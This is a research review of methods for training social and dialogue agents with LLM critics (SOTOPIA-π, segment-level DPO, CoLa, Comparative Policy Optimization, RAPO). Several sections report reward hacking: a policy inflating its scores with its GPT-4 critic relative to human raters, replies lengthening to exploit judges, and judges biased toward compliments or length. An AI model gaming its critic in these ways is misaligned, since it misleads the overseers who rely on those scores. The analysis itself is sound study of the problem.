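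A small safety test used one task, in which a character wants to injure somebody, and nine conversations per model. The untrained model's character always went ahead with the plan. After both stages of training the rate was 44%, the same as GPT-4's, but after either stage alone it was still 100%, and the character used more toxic words than before training. This is odd, but the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

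### The gap between GPT-4's scores and human scores

On GPT-4's scores, a model with 7 billion parameters had caught up with its teacher. Wang and colleagues then had people score 28 conversations per model, drawn from the 14 hardest scenarios, without knowing which character the model under test had played. These are the goal scores that GPT-4 and the human raters gave to the same conversations:

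| Who played the character | GPT-4's score | Human score | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| After self-reinforcement | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| After behaviour cloning | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| After both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The full training raised the model's score by 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings but by only 1.40, a bit more than half as much, in the human ratings. The trained model scored 0.18 points below GPT-4 when GPT-4 was the rater and 0.96 below when people were.

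The correlation also fell, from 0.76 to 0.58. A uniform increase in GPT-4's scores would not have changed the correlation, so GPT-4 had also become worse at identifying which of the trained model's conversations went well. That is a more serious problem than inflated scores for anyone who wants to use them for another round of training.

The sample is small. The improvement in human goal scores from the untrained model to the fully trained one just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the difference in human scores between the trained model and GPT-4 is further from it (p = 0.213). The team reports no test on the gap. GPT-4's 5.71 may also have been partly luck, since it gave the same model 5.34 on a larger set of 140 hard conversations. Still, the gap widened with every addition to the training, which chance alone would be unlikely to produce.

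The other dimensions make the result more convincing because they are evidence against a general drift towards leniency. GPT-4 overrated the untrained model's believability by 3.00 points and the trained model's by only 1.91. Its overall scores were too high by 0.84 before training and 0.85 after. The overrating grew for goal completion, the only dimension used to choose which conversations to copy, and for knowledge, but it shrank for believability, relationships and social rules.

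The selection of training conversations partly explains how imitation could produce such a gap, even though the policy never searches for replies that GPT-4 overrates. As with the recorded ratings in Stable Alignment, the policy copies the critic's mistakes. If GPT-4 gives undeserved points to conversations that end with a warm summary of the agreement, more of them survive the filter, and the policy learns that habit along with the real skills.

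GPT-4 was also the teacher and the judge, and language-model judges tend to favour output from related models. This can't be the full explanation, though, because GPT-4 overrated its own conversations by only 0.64.

A third possibility, which nobody tested, is that the trained model concedes too much. Human raters also scored GPT-3.5, the partner in every conversation. Its goal score was 2.98 opposite the untrained model, 3.64 opposite GPT-4 and 5.55 opposite the fully trained model. The rise from 2.98 to 5.55 was larger than the trained model's own. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two sides more often reach an agreement that suits both. They may well be right, but GPT-4 got more for itself than the trained model did and conceded less. As a rater, GPT-4 might give a friendly deal on the partner's terms a higher score than would a person who checks it against the character's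 goal.

The trained model did improve, so this is at most a partial case of gaming the critic. Still, it is early evidence, from 2024, that training on a critic's ratings can make a model look better to the critic than to people. Better judges have not solved the problem. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 with human annotators on 50 everyday dialogues and, even after careful prompt engineering, found correlations of only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style. Using several judges reduces random errors, and *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes training on SOTOPIA with a jury of them. But as that paper acknowledges, averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share.

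### What the failed conversations could have taught

SOTOPIA-π's self-reinforcement discards eight conversations out of ten. Suppose a policy plays the chair buyer ten times. It greets the seller and admires the chair every time, but it opens at $60 in the two best conversations and at $80 in the eight failures. Anyone who compares the two groups can see that the opening bid made the difference. Training only on the two good conversations leaves out this comparison, so it makes the greeting, the compliment and the $60 bid all more likely, although only the bid affected the outcome.

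Imitation also does little to discourage the bad habit. It makes opening at $60 more likely, and opening at $80 becomes less likely only because the probabilities have to add up to one. If the buyer makes another mistake in the failed conversations, such as naming its maximum price in turn 4, and the good conversations never reach that situation, the training does nothing to discourage it.

The filter works worst on hard tasks because it ranks conversations within each task. If all ten attempts at a task fail, the two least bad still go into the training set as examples to imitate. Group ranking has much the same problem.

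Bad conversations are useful only if the training method can identify which parts were bad. Most of what a failed negotiator says is harmless, so training the model against all of it would discourage politeness as well as bad bids.

### Segment-level DPO, step by step

Kong, Ma and colleagues (*SDPO*, 2025) address this by contrasting only the part of the conversation where things went wrong. (This report calls their method segment-level preference training because a self-distillation method is also abbreviated SDPO.) They compare it with two simpler ways of applying DPO to a conversation. Turn-level DPO pairs a bad turn with a better one, and whole-session DPO pairs a complete bad conversation with a complete good one.

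Turn-level pairs give a clean comparison but cover too little, because reaching a goal usually takes several good turns in a row. Whole-session pairs mark every turn in the bad conversation as bad, even the greeting. The two conversations also run separately from the first turn, so the better one may have scored higher because its partner was easier.

The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, first learns by behaviour cloning from GPT-4 Turbo conversations. It then plays SOTOPIA-π's training tasks against itself and against GPT-4o. Any conversation with a goal score below 7 becomes a candidate for correction.

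In one of the team's examples, Isabelle wants to persuade Amara, an acquaintance, to go camping at the weekend. Amara's private goal is to do something in the city and avoid camping. The policy plays Isabelle, who suggests camping in turn 1. Amara proposes a local park instead in turn 2. In turn 3 Isabelle praises campfires and suggests a nearby campsite. Amara is still worried about comfort, and in turn 4 she suggests a hotel near a park. In turn 5 Isabelle calls this a great compromise and gives up on camping. The remaining turns are pleasantries. Isabelle scores 2 for her goal and 2 for the relationship.

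**Finding the turn that went wrong.** GPT-4o reads the conversation and picks a turn that mattered for the goal and could have been better. Here it picks turn 3, Isabelle's first reply after the disagreement, because her attempt to accommodate Amara is unconvincing. (Turn 3 was the commonest choice across the whole dataset, at 48%.)

The policy goes back to the end of turn 2 and plays the rest of the conversation five times. One new attempt is worse than the original, with a goal score of 0 and a relationship score of −1. The best attempt scores 6 for goal and 3 for relationship. In it, Isabelle accepts the park, then asks whether Amara might later try a single easy night of camping to see if she likes it. Amara is curious and agrees to a relaxed one-night trip on Sunday, and Isabelle offers to look up parks and campsites.

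The method keeps the continuation with the highest goal score and uses the relationship score to break ties. If the best continuation doesn't improve on the original, the method discards the pair. Here the best continuation scores 6 and the original scores 2, so the method keeps the pair.

**Selecting matching segments.** GPT-4o now reads both versions and chooses the part of the better one that accounts for its higher score, starting at the first turn that differs. It chooses turns 3 to 5, and the method takes the same turns from the bad version so that both segments have the same length. Training uses neither the two opening turns, which are identical, nor the goodbyes after turn 5.

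**Applying the loss.** The loss is DPO's, with a sum over the policy's turns in the segment:

loss = −log σ( β · Σₜ [ log( π(y⁺ₜ|h⁺ₜ) / π₀(y⁺ₜ|h⁺ₜ) ) − log( π(y⁻ₜ|h⁻ₜ) / π₀(y⁻ₜ|h⁻ₜ) ) ] )

Here y⁺ₜ is the policy's turn t in the better version, h⁺ₜ is the history before that turn, and y⁻ₜ and h⁻ₜ are the corresponding turn and history in the worse version. The starting model π₀ is the policy after behaviour cloning. Amara's turn 4 is in the history the model reads, but the loss doesn't train the policy to produce it.

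Suppose that after some training, Isabelle's better turn 3 is four times as likely as before and her better turn 5 twice as likely. Her original turn 3 is half as likely, and her original turn 5 is as likely as before. The combined shift in favour of the better version is a factor of 4 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 16. The natural logarithm of 16 is 2.77, and multiplying it by the team's β of 0.1 gives 0.277. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.56. Turn-level DPO would compare only the two versions of turn 3, a factor of 8, and would do nothing to make the offer to look up campsites more likely. Kong and colleagues tracked the probabilities during turn-level training and found that it had almost no effect on later turns.

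### Why the segments have the same length

The term Z(x) cancels in DPO only when both replies follow the same conversation history. This holds at turn 3, but by turn 5 the two versions have different histories, so their Z terms would differ and would not cancel.

Kong and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the drift penalty. Ordinary DPO compares the policy with the starting model one reply at a time. Their version compares how often each model would reach a particular history and then give a particular reply. These frequencies cover every possible history at once, so the same constant Z applies to all histories. Each of the policy's turns then adds one β · log Z to its side of the comparison. These terms cancel if both sides have the same number of turns, but three turns against two would leave one term over.

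The last step of the published derivation may not give the published loss, which counts each turn once. How often the policy reaches turn 5 depends on what it generated in turn 3, so putting the frequencies into the formula seems to count turn 3 twice and turn 5 once. The argument for equal lengths holds either way.

Experiments with unequal segments support the rule. When the bad segment was longer than the good one, training collapsed and the model could no longer hold a normal conversation. When the good segment was longer, training worked but gave lower scores than equal lengths did. The collapse probably happened because the policy can reduce the loss by making everything it says less likely, including the good turns. If the bad segment has more turns, its total log-probability falls faster. This would be a simpler cause than the leftover constant.

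### Results against turn-level and whole-session DPO

The table gives scores for goal completion and relationship on all 90 SOTOPIA scenarios. In self-chat, the same model plays both characters. ETO and DMPO are existing versions of whole-session DPO.

| Model | Self-chat, goal | Self-chat, relationship | With GPT-4o, goal | With GPT-4o, relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.90 | 2.67 | 7.90 | 2.67 |
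| Llama-8B after behaviour cloning | 7.81 | 3.05 | 7.53 | 2.78 |
| + imitation of the better conversations | 7.76 | 3.05 | 7.65 | 2.88 |
| + turn-level DPO | 7.95 | 3.28 | 7.80 | 2.97 |
| + whole-session DPO (ETO) | 8.29 | 3.39 | 8.02 | 3.03 |
| + whole-session DPO (DMPO) | 8.28 | 3.37 | 8.00 | 2.98 |
| + segment-level DPO | 8.56 | 3.69 | 8.13 | 3.16 |

The third row is the most useful for judging how much the bad conversations help. It shows the result of training the model to imitate the same better conversations that segment-level DPO uses, without the bad ones. With GPT-4o as the partner, imitation adds only 0.12 to the goal score, compared with 0.60 for segment-level DPO. In self-chat, imitation adds nothing.

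The two methods here share a starting model and a set of good conversations, so this result is better evidence for training on bad examples than the comparison between MATRIX and Stable Alignment was against it. Imitation can still work, as in MATRIX, where the model was trained on answers it had rewritten after working through their consequences. The better conversations here are the policy's own attempts that happened to go well, so it could already produce them and learns less from copying them.

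Whole-session DPO produced the weaker policy even though it had higher-scoring conversations to learn from, which supports the complaint about noise. With five attempts each, conversations from scratch reached an average goal score of 8.78, compared with 8.62 for those that restarted in the middle. When GPT-4 Turbo supplied the good examples, its continuations scored higher than the policy's own but trained it less well. *DeepSeekMath* likewise found an advantage in training on a model's current output.

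Segment-level DPO leads whole-session DPO by only 0.27 points in self-chat and 0.11 with GPT-4o as the partner, on a ten-point scale and from a single test run. Self-chat inflates the score of any method that makes the model more accommodating, since both characters benefit. On the hard scenarios with GPT-4o-mini as the partner, segment-level DPO and ETO tied at 5.20. A second policy, built on Mistral, did give the same ordering, with segment-level DPO ahead of DMPO by 0.17 points when the partner was GPT-4o.

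Letting GPT-4o choose the segment length helps even less. It chose three turns in 89% of cases. In self-chat, a fixed length of three scored 8.40, against 8.56 with GPT-4o's choices. With GPT-4o as the partner, the scores were 8.10 and 8.13.

The judge is a bigger worry, because GPT-4o located the errors, chose the segments and scored the final conversations. Three members of the team checked its work on 40 pairs. On average, they rated its choice of turn correct in 27.3 cases, ambiguous in 10.7 and wrong in 2.0, and they rated its segments about the same. That is decent for a task where people often disagree about what the mistake was. But the team reports no human scores for the trained policies. In SOTOPIA-π, the small model's near-parity with GPT-4 largely disappeared when people did the scoring, so the claim that an 8-billion-parameter model beats GPT-4o, which is based on GPT-4o's own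 scores, needs to be checked with human scoring too.

The trained policy also talks more, using about 535 words per conversation against GPT-4o, up from about 378 after behaviour cloning. Kong and colleagues argue that good social strategies take more words, and the policy still beat the other multi-turn methods when they stopped conversations after ten turns. The claim that good strategies take more words is doubtful, because in the original SOTOPIA experiments people were better than GPT-4 at reaching their goals and used only 16.8 words per turn, compared with GPT-4's 45.5.

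In this work, behaviour cloning lowered Llama's goal score against GPT-4o from 7.70 to 7.53, which the team attributes to the model becoming easier to persuade. This result is relevant to the gap in SOTOPIA-π because it fits the suspicion that the policy trained there had learned to give in politely.

### CoLa and the problem of credit

Segment-level DPO relies on GPT-4o to identify the turn at fault. *CoLa* (Sharma and Goldwasser, 2025) omits this step and does not attempt credit assignment.

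In CoLa, a small model called the guide helps another model, the reasoner, solve a problem by asking questions and giving hints. The guide is the policy being trained and has 3 billion parameters, while the reasoner stays fixed. Neither model has the answer. The problems include questions about everyday social situations and Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups.

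Training starts with fewer than ten human demonstrations per task. GPT-4 imitates them to produce thousands of conversations, and a program labels most of these successful or unsuccessful by checking the final answer. The guide first learns to copy the successful conversations. A separate critic with 1 billion parameters trains on both successful and unsuccessful ones.

To train the critic, the method cuts each conversation after every turn by the guide and gives each piece the label of the whole conversation. If a conversation has three guide turns and ends in the wrong answer, all three pieces are labeled "unsuccessful". The critic then judges the guide's new conversations turn by turn, without access to the right answers. Each turn gets a reward of +1 if the critic predicts success and −1 if it doesn't, and reinforcement learning trains the guide on these rewards.

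Training the guide improved results on both tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the reasoner, adding the untrained guide lowered accuracy on the social questions from 79.8% to 76.5%. Copying successful conversations raised the pair's accuracy to 83.1%, and training with the critic raised it to 85.6%. On Connections, the share of puzzles solved rose from 10.8% to 27.0% and then to 32.4% over the same three stages. The critic's contribution is hard to isolate because the last stage also used additional problems.

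Suppose the guide asks an excellent first question, makes a sensible second remark and then talks the reasoner out of the right answer. The critic's training data label all three turns as failures. If the guide instead begins with a misleading hint and later undoes its effect, the hint is labeled a success.

Over thousands of conversations, some of this averages out. Good questions appear more often in conversations that end well, so the critic can learn to estimate the chance of success from any given point. But that chance doesn't measure how much the latest turn contributed. If the guide makes a poor remark that cuts the chance of success from nine in ten to six in ten, the remark will probably still get +1, because the conversation is more likely to succeed than fail. A brilliant remark that raises the chance from one in ten to four in ten will probably get −1, because the conversation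 is still more likely to fail.

CoLa's algorithm, PPO, partly corrects for this by subtracting the reward a second network predicted. That would bring both remarks' scores close to zero, but making the poor one's negative and the brilliant one's positive would require measuring how much each turn changed the chance of success.

Sharma and Goldwasser tested the critic on complete conversations, so the test doesn't show whether it credits the right turns. On the social questions, the trained critic had an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. That is only slightly better than the score of about 0.87 that a critic would have got by calling every conversation successful, because the guide and reasoner in this test got about 78% of the questions right. A later version of the critic, trained further alongside the guide, reached 0.96.

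### Credit for single turns

GRPO has the same difficulty when a conversation gets one reward at the end. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that a useful question, an error and the later repair of that error all receive the same advantage. Ranking several candidates at every turn would address this, but the number of conversations grows exponentially. Candidates have to follow the same history to be compared fairly, and each one leads to a different next turn that needs candidates of its own. Four candidates at each of ten turns make 4¹⁰ conversations, about a million. *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional support, rejects the approach for this reason. Segment-level DPO avoids this growth by branching only once per failed conversation, at the turn GPT-4o identifies as the error.

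Several newer methods assign credit to each turn based on the other party's reaction. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* keeps a check of the result at the end of the conversation and adds credit based on the user's next message. In *EIBench* (2026), a simulated user has an emotional state that changes after each reply, and a turn earns reward if it leaves the user less upset or more willing to talk. *MICA* combines each turn's immediate reward with the rewards that follow it. Sotopia-RL, a successor to SOTOPIA-π, instead uses a language model to divide the credit among the utterances.

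Scoring single turns has its own weakness, because it can miss problems that only show up over a whole conversation. *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a role-playing agent that ends every reply to a distressed user with a question, such as "Did something happen?" Each reply looks attentive, so a critic that reads them one at a time scores them highly, even though the agent asks questions whatever the user says.

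Their remedy is to have two models continue the same conversation for ten turns each. A judge scores the two stretches, and a version of DPO trains on the pair. This keeps the shared starting point of segment-level DPO but doesn't locate the error, so training again penalizes good turns in the losing stretch. However, the judge agrees with people much more often than one that scores single turns. When three annotators ranked five models after long conversations with each, the judge agreed with them on 83% of comparisons for interactive ability. The same kind of judge agreed on 20% when it scored one turn at a time, well below the 50% expected by chance.

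## Comparative Policy Optimization and RAPO: critics that rank a group of replies

A critic that reads one reply at a time has nothing to compare it with, so its scores vary. According to *CPO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the same reply might get 0.8 on one reading and 0.7 or 0.9 on the next. Two methods for training dialogue models, Comparative Policy Optimization and RAPO (Reaction Aware Policy Optimization), try to make rewards steadier by showing the critic a group of replies to the same message.

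### How normalisation magnifies noise

GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides by the standard deviation to get the reply's advantage. If a critic scores four replies 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the average is 0.8025 and the standard deviation is about 0.00433, so the last reply gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. Scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 would give the same advantages. A gap of 0.01, well within the critic's own variation, therefore affects the policy as much as a gap of 0.7. The top reply's advantage is also larger than the +1.34 it would get for first place in a ranking of four.

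The problem gets worse as the policy improves. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on open-ended tasks such as planning trips. As training went on, the agents' answers became more alike and their scores bunched together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. When the judge scored the same answers repeatedly, the scores for one answer varied about as much as the scores for different answers. Much of the apparent difference in quality in a single round of scoring was therefore probably noise.

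Normalisation also magnifies a critic's consistent preferences, which do more harm than random errors. If a critic adds 0.01 for a compliment, nobody checking its scores would notice, but in a group of otherwise equal replies, the only one with a compliment gets +1.73 every time. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on image generation, calls this an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking to it.

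One remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) do in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. The last reply in the example would then get only +0.0075. Small differences in score stay small, but the scores are as noisy as before, and the policy learns almost nothing from a group when the critic scores the replies almost equally. Comparative Policy Optimization and RAPO keep the division and try to improve the scores instead.

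### One critic, sixteen replies

Ye, Wang and their colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, designed Comparative Policy Optimization for role-play, in which a model plays a character to entertain a user. In one of their examples, Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, is leaning against a peach tree and eating peaches on the eve of a heavenly banquet. Many different lines could suit him next, and people will disagree about which is the most entertaining.

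The policy first learns by imitation from about 13,000 role-play dialogues and a collection of stories. It then talks to a simulated user that is prompted to be rather passive, responding without adding anything new, so the policy has to move the plot along. At each point the policy writes 16 replies. The critic is Qwen2.5-72B, an open model several times larger than any of the policies.

Ordinary GRPO would call the critic once for each reply o, with the same criteria each time:

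rᵢ = critic( oᵢ | criteria )

Comparative Policy Optimization calls it once for the whole group:

( r₁, …, r₁₆ ) = critic( o₁, …, o₁₆ | criteria )

The prompt lists seven criteria, including an inventive plot, consistency with the character and how strongly the reply invites the user to join in. The critic analyzes each reply in writing, compares them, and gives each a rank and a score between 0 and 1. The method uses the score as the reward, so the reward reflects how much better one reply is than another, which a ranking alone would not show.

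Scoring the replies together helps because a critic is stricter on some readings than on others. Suppose one reading is 0.05 stricter than the rest. If the critic reads each reply separately, the extra strictness lowers only some of the scores, which can change the ranking. If it reads them together, the extra strictness lowers all 16 scores equally, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average.

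The team tested this on 50 conversations with five replies each, scored by people and by three language models. Scoring the replies together raised the models' correlation with the human scores by 25% for DeepSeek-R1, 21% for GPT-4o and 15% for Qwen2.5-72B, which served as the critic in training. These are relative increases, so a 15% gain would raise a correlation of 0.40 to 0.46. The paper summarizes the gains as "up to 20%".

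### The length penalty

The critic's prompt says to punish overlong answers severely. That apparently wasn't enough, because without a separate control on length the policy's replies grew to the maximum within a few training steps. Ye and colleagues therefore added a penalty that depends only on the number of tokens, L:

| Length of reply | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Up to 68 tokens | 0 |
| 69 to 128 tokens | (68 − L) / 128 |
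| More than 128 tokens | −1 |

The final reward is the critic's score plus the penalty, with negative totals set to 0. For example, a 100-token reply that the critic scores at 0.8 loses 0.25 and gets a final reward of 0.55. With the penalty, the average reply length stayed under control throughout training.

Judges that favour long replies can also distort the evaluation. The team trained other copies of the policy with DPO, pairing the best and worst reply from each group of 16. These policies wrote replies that averaged the full 128 tokens, and scored higher than Comparative Policy Optimization on both of the paper's standard benchmarks. The team suspects that the automatic graders were rewarding length.

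### Small gains on benchmarks, and an arena for whole conversations

The CharacterEval and CharacterBench benchmarks both grade single replies using models trained for that task. The best commercial models in the comparison scored 3.51 on CharacterEval and 4.07 on CharacterBench.

| Policy | Benchmark | After imitation only | + GRPO | + Comparative Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | CharacterEval | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.36 |
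| Qwen2.5-14B | CharacterEval | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| Llama-3-8B | CharacterEval | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CharacterBench | 3.33 | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CharacterBench | 3.57 | 3.55 | 3.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | CharacterBench | 3.29 | 3.31 | 3.36 |

The method beats GRPO by 0.01 to 0.08 points. On CharacterEval, two of the three policies scored the same after training as before, so for those two the method only avoided the slight decline that GRPO caused.

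Joint scoring made a bigger difference to DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, picking the contrast pairs from joint scores instead of separate ones raised the CharacterEval result from 3.29 to 3.47. But when Llama was trained only to imitate the best reply in each group, joint scoring made its results slightly worse on both benchmarks.

In tests like these, the model continues a conversation that somebody else wrote, which may not show how it would handle one of its own. The team built CharacterArena to compare whole conversations. It works like this:

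1. The arena picks one of 294 characters and a scene that DeepSeek-R1 has written for it.
2. Two models each play the character for 15 turns with the same simulated user.
3. DeepSeek-R1 reads both conversations and picks the one that would make a real user keep chatting, or declares a tie.
4. After 50 scenes for every pair of models, the results go into a table of win rates.

Comparative Policy Optimization beat GRPO and the imitation-only model in the arena with all three base models. The result is useful because the critic only compared single replies during training. However, the arena uses the same characters as training, so it doesn't show how the policy would play new ones.

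When three graduate students judged conversations from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the method still won, but by a smaller margin than in the arena. The students' agreement was only moderate (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which may explain part of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 is also an imperfect substitute for human judges. On pairs where five annotators all agreed, it agreed with them 73.9% of the time, and it did worse when they were divided.

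### RAPO: judging a reply by the reaction to it

Comparative Policy Optimization still relies on a critic to predict what a user would enjoy. RAPO, the method in Ye and colleagues' 2026 paper on emotional support, first has a simulated user respond to each reply, then gives the critic those responses to read.

The training conversations come from ESConv, a collection of 1,295 dialogues in which trained annotators played people seeking and giving support. RAPO uses GPT-4o to filter about 13,000 turns down to 5,412. The stated aim is to keep pivotal turns, where the supporter's reply changed the user's emotional state or the course of the conversation, and to drop stock phrases that the policy would otherwise train on repeatedly.

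The published prompt only checks whether a reply shows a meaningful support skill, and rejects greetings, small talk and empty acknowledgements. It doesn't check whether the user felt better afterwards. The selection did make imitation less harmful. Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.72 on the EmoHarbor benchmark with it and 1.58 without it, but the untrained model still scored higher.

At each selected turn, the policy writes four replies, each starting with a label for its strategy, such as validation or inquiry. ESC-Role, a model built to imitate people in distress, reacts to each one. DeepSeek-R1, the critic, then reads the conversation, the four replies and the four reactions together. It is prompted to take the user's side and mark down formulaic empathy. For each reply it returns a written critique, a rank and a score between 0 and 1, with no ties in rank or score. As in Comparative Policy Optimization,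 the scores go into GRPO, along with a length penalty that starts at 120 tokens.

### Learning from the written critique

A low score doesn't show what was wrong with a reply. RAPO gets this information from the critique through self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself.

The method takes the lowest-scoring reply in each group. The copy, or teacher, receives the conversation, the user's reaction to that reply, and the critic's comments on the reply. The published prompt for emotional support also includes an example of a better reply. Given this information, the teacher computes the probability of every possible next token at each position in the low-scoring reply. The policy, which sees only the conversation, learns to match those probabilities.

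With x for the conversation, w for the worst reply, f for the feedback and q for the teacher, the loss is:

L_SD = Σₜ Σₐ π( a | x, w₍<t₎ ) · log[ π( a | x, w₍<t₎ ) / q( a | x, f, w₍<t₎ ) ]

The first sum runs over positions in the reply and the second over the tokens that could come next. (To save computation, RAPO handles the 256 most important tokens individually and lumps the rest together.) The loss is zero if the feedback wouldn't change anything. The full objective, which training tries to make large, combines this with GRPO:

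J = J_GRPO − η · L_SD

The team sets η to 0.001.

Suppose the worst reply to the user with the failed presentation is "It was only a presentation", and the critique is that this belittles the user's effort. GRPO makes every token of the reply less likely by the same rule, including the harmless "It was". The teacher doesn't lower the probability of "It was", but it might give "only" a probability of 0.1 where the policy gives 0.5. The policy therefore learns to avoid "only" in particular. This assigns credit within a single reply without anyone having to write a corrected version.

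How much the critique contributes is hard to work out from the paper. Its theoretical analysis adds the two signals together for each token:

combined advantage = GRPO advantage + η · log( q / π )

If the scores are evenly spaced, the worst of four replies has an advantage of −1.34. The logarithm of 0.1 / 0.5 is −1.61, so the combined advantage for "only" is −1.34 − 0.0016, and the critique makes almost no difference. But the paper's main formulas average the GRPO term over all the replies and their tokens, while L_SD is a plain sum over tokens. For a reply of 80 tokens, the critique's effect on "only" would then be more than a third as large as GRPO's. How much the critique matters therefore depends on which version the code uses.

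The experiments suggest that the critiques and simulated reactions have a modest effect. On EmoHarbor, the full method scored 2.27 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 2.22 without the critiques, 2.18 without the simulated reactions, and 2.15 without either. The version without either is Comparative Policy Optimization, applied to emotional support with a written list of criteria.

One pair of sample conversations shows the behaviour the team wanted. A user is upset about a roommate who doesn't wash the dishes. The GRPO policy responds to the user's second message with a five-point plan that ends in mediation. The RAPO policy asks two rounds of questions before it suggests a chore chart. The team chose this example, so it doesn't show how common the difference is.

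### RAPO's results on three base models

EmoHarbor tests support for 100 user profiles. GPT-4o plays the person in distress and also grades the conversation, on ten dimensions from 1 to 5. These are the averages:

| Base model | Untrained | GRPO | Comparative Policy Optimization | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.10 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.59 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.99 | 2.59 | 3.03 | 3.04 |

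RAPO has the highest score in every row, but its gains over the untrained models are small (0.17, 0.08 and 0.05). Ye and colleagues emphasise a 12.4% improvement over GRPO for Qwen2.5, but that figure looks better partly because GRPO had made the model worse. With Llama, GRPO lowered the score by 0.40 points, and RAPO beat Comparative Policy Optimization by only 0.01.

The breakdown by dimension is even less encouraging. For Qwen2.5, nearly half of the total gain came from sounding more human and from safety. Mood improvement, the dimension closest to what RAPO is supposed to optimise, rose from 1.21 to 1.26. Llama's mood score also rose by 0.05, but its scores for engagement and for sounding human fell.

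Scores on a second benchmark, ESC-Eval, are too close to separate the methods. Its grader, the model ESC-Rank, gave RAPO an overall score of 2.00 with all three base models and gave almost every other trained model between 1.94 and 2.00. ESC-Eval's simulated user is ESC-Role, the same model that reacted to the policy's replies in training.

The team trained only Qwen2.5-7B on SOTOPIA, with Qwen3-8B playing the other character. The critic's most important criterion was progress towards the character's goal. The table shows goal scores from conversations in which the trained model played both characters and GPT-4o judged.

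| Method | All scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.91 | 6.21 |
| GRPO | 8.31 | 6.97 |
| GRPO with rewards for each step | 8.42 | 7.11 |
| Comparative Policy Optimization | 8.13 | 7.14 |
| RAPO | 8.41 | 7.19 |

The improvement over the untrained model is much larger here, especially on the hard scenarios. It's less clear that group comparison caused it. Ordinary GRPO beat Comparative Policy Optimization on the full set, and GRPO with step rewards matched RAPO. The team took both GRPO results from another paper, so differences in the set-up could explain gaps this small.

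RAPO scored 8.22 on all scenarios and 6.94 on the hard ones with GPT-4o as the partner. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) later trained the same base model to choose a strategy before each reply. That model scored higher, at 8.78 and 7.65, with GPT-4o as both partner and judge.

All of these scores come from models. The human evidence for RAPO comes from paired comparisons on 50 dialogues per task. Against Comparative Policy Optimization, RAPO won 42% and lost 24% on emotional support, and won 46% and lost 28% on SOTOPIA. The rest were ties. On emotional support that is 21 wins to 12 losses, and a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in six if people had no preference. RAPO won more often than it lost on both tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But people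 never compared RAPO with the untrained models, the comparison where GPT-4o's scores leave the most doubt.

RAPO also takes longer to train than Comparative Policy Optimization, because a second model has to generate a reaction to every reply. Training for emotional support on eight GPUs took about 13 hours with RAPO, compared with 9 for Comparative Policy Optimization.

### What a comparison can fix

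Joint ranking makes the rewards steadier. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a paper on reasoning about text and images, had a judge assess the same set of replies repeatedly. The average variance of a reply's reward was 0.026 with separate scoring and 0.016 with joint ranking. But a steady critic can still be wrong. For example, a critic that always put the longest reply first would have no variance. The higher correlation with human scores in Comparative Policy Optimization is better evidence for joint ranking, because it measures whether the critic is right.

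*GRRM* points out that when a critic ranks a worse reply above a better one, GRPO pushes the policy in the wrong direction. If the critic swaps the first and last of four replies, the worst gets an advantage of +1.34 and the best gets −1.34.

Some such mistakes come from the order in which the critic reads the replies, since language-model judges often favour a particular position. In GRPO this bias mostly just adds noise. The policy samples its replies independently, so if the critic reads them in the order they were sampled, chance decides which one gets the favoured position.

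Zhang and colleagues remove it by comparing replies in pairs and reading each pair in both orders. This takes many more calls to the judge. Sixteen replies make 120 pairs, so ArenaRL uses a knockout tournament instead. It first compares 15 of the replies with the policy's most predictable one to seed the tournament, then runs the rounds with the strongest seed against the weakest. That takes about 30 comparisons. Without the seeding, the two best replies could meet in the first round, and one would get a low rank. The team found the seeded tournament almost as accurate as comparing every pair.

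Ranking also eliminates ties by forcing an order on replies that may be equally good. RAPO's critic must give four different scores even if it cannot distinguish between the replies, and GRPO then magnifies the gaps between those scores.

Wang and colleagues use a second reward when the replies in a group nearly tie. If the scores for progress towards the goal vary enough within the group, their method trains the policy on those scores. If they don't, a critic scores the replies together for how well each one follows the chosen strategy, and the policy trains on those scores instead. Removing the strategy reward lowered the goal score from 7.63 to 7.50, so it seems to help a little.

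### What a comparison leaves out

Comparing replies side by side doesn't remove a critic's preference for a certain feature. In Comparative Policy Optimization, the critic saw all 16 replies together and was told to punish long ones, but the replies still grew longer until a fixed formula stopped them. Comparison may even make critics easier to game. In a debate experiment at Google DeepMind, policies gamed a judge faster when it compared answers in pairs.

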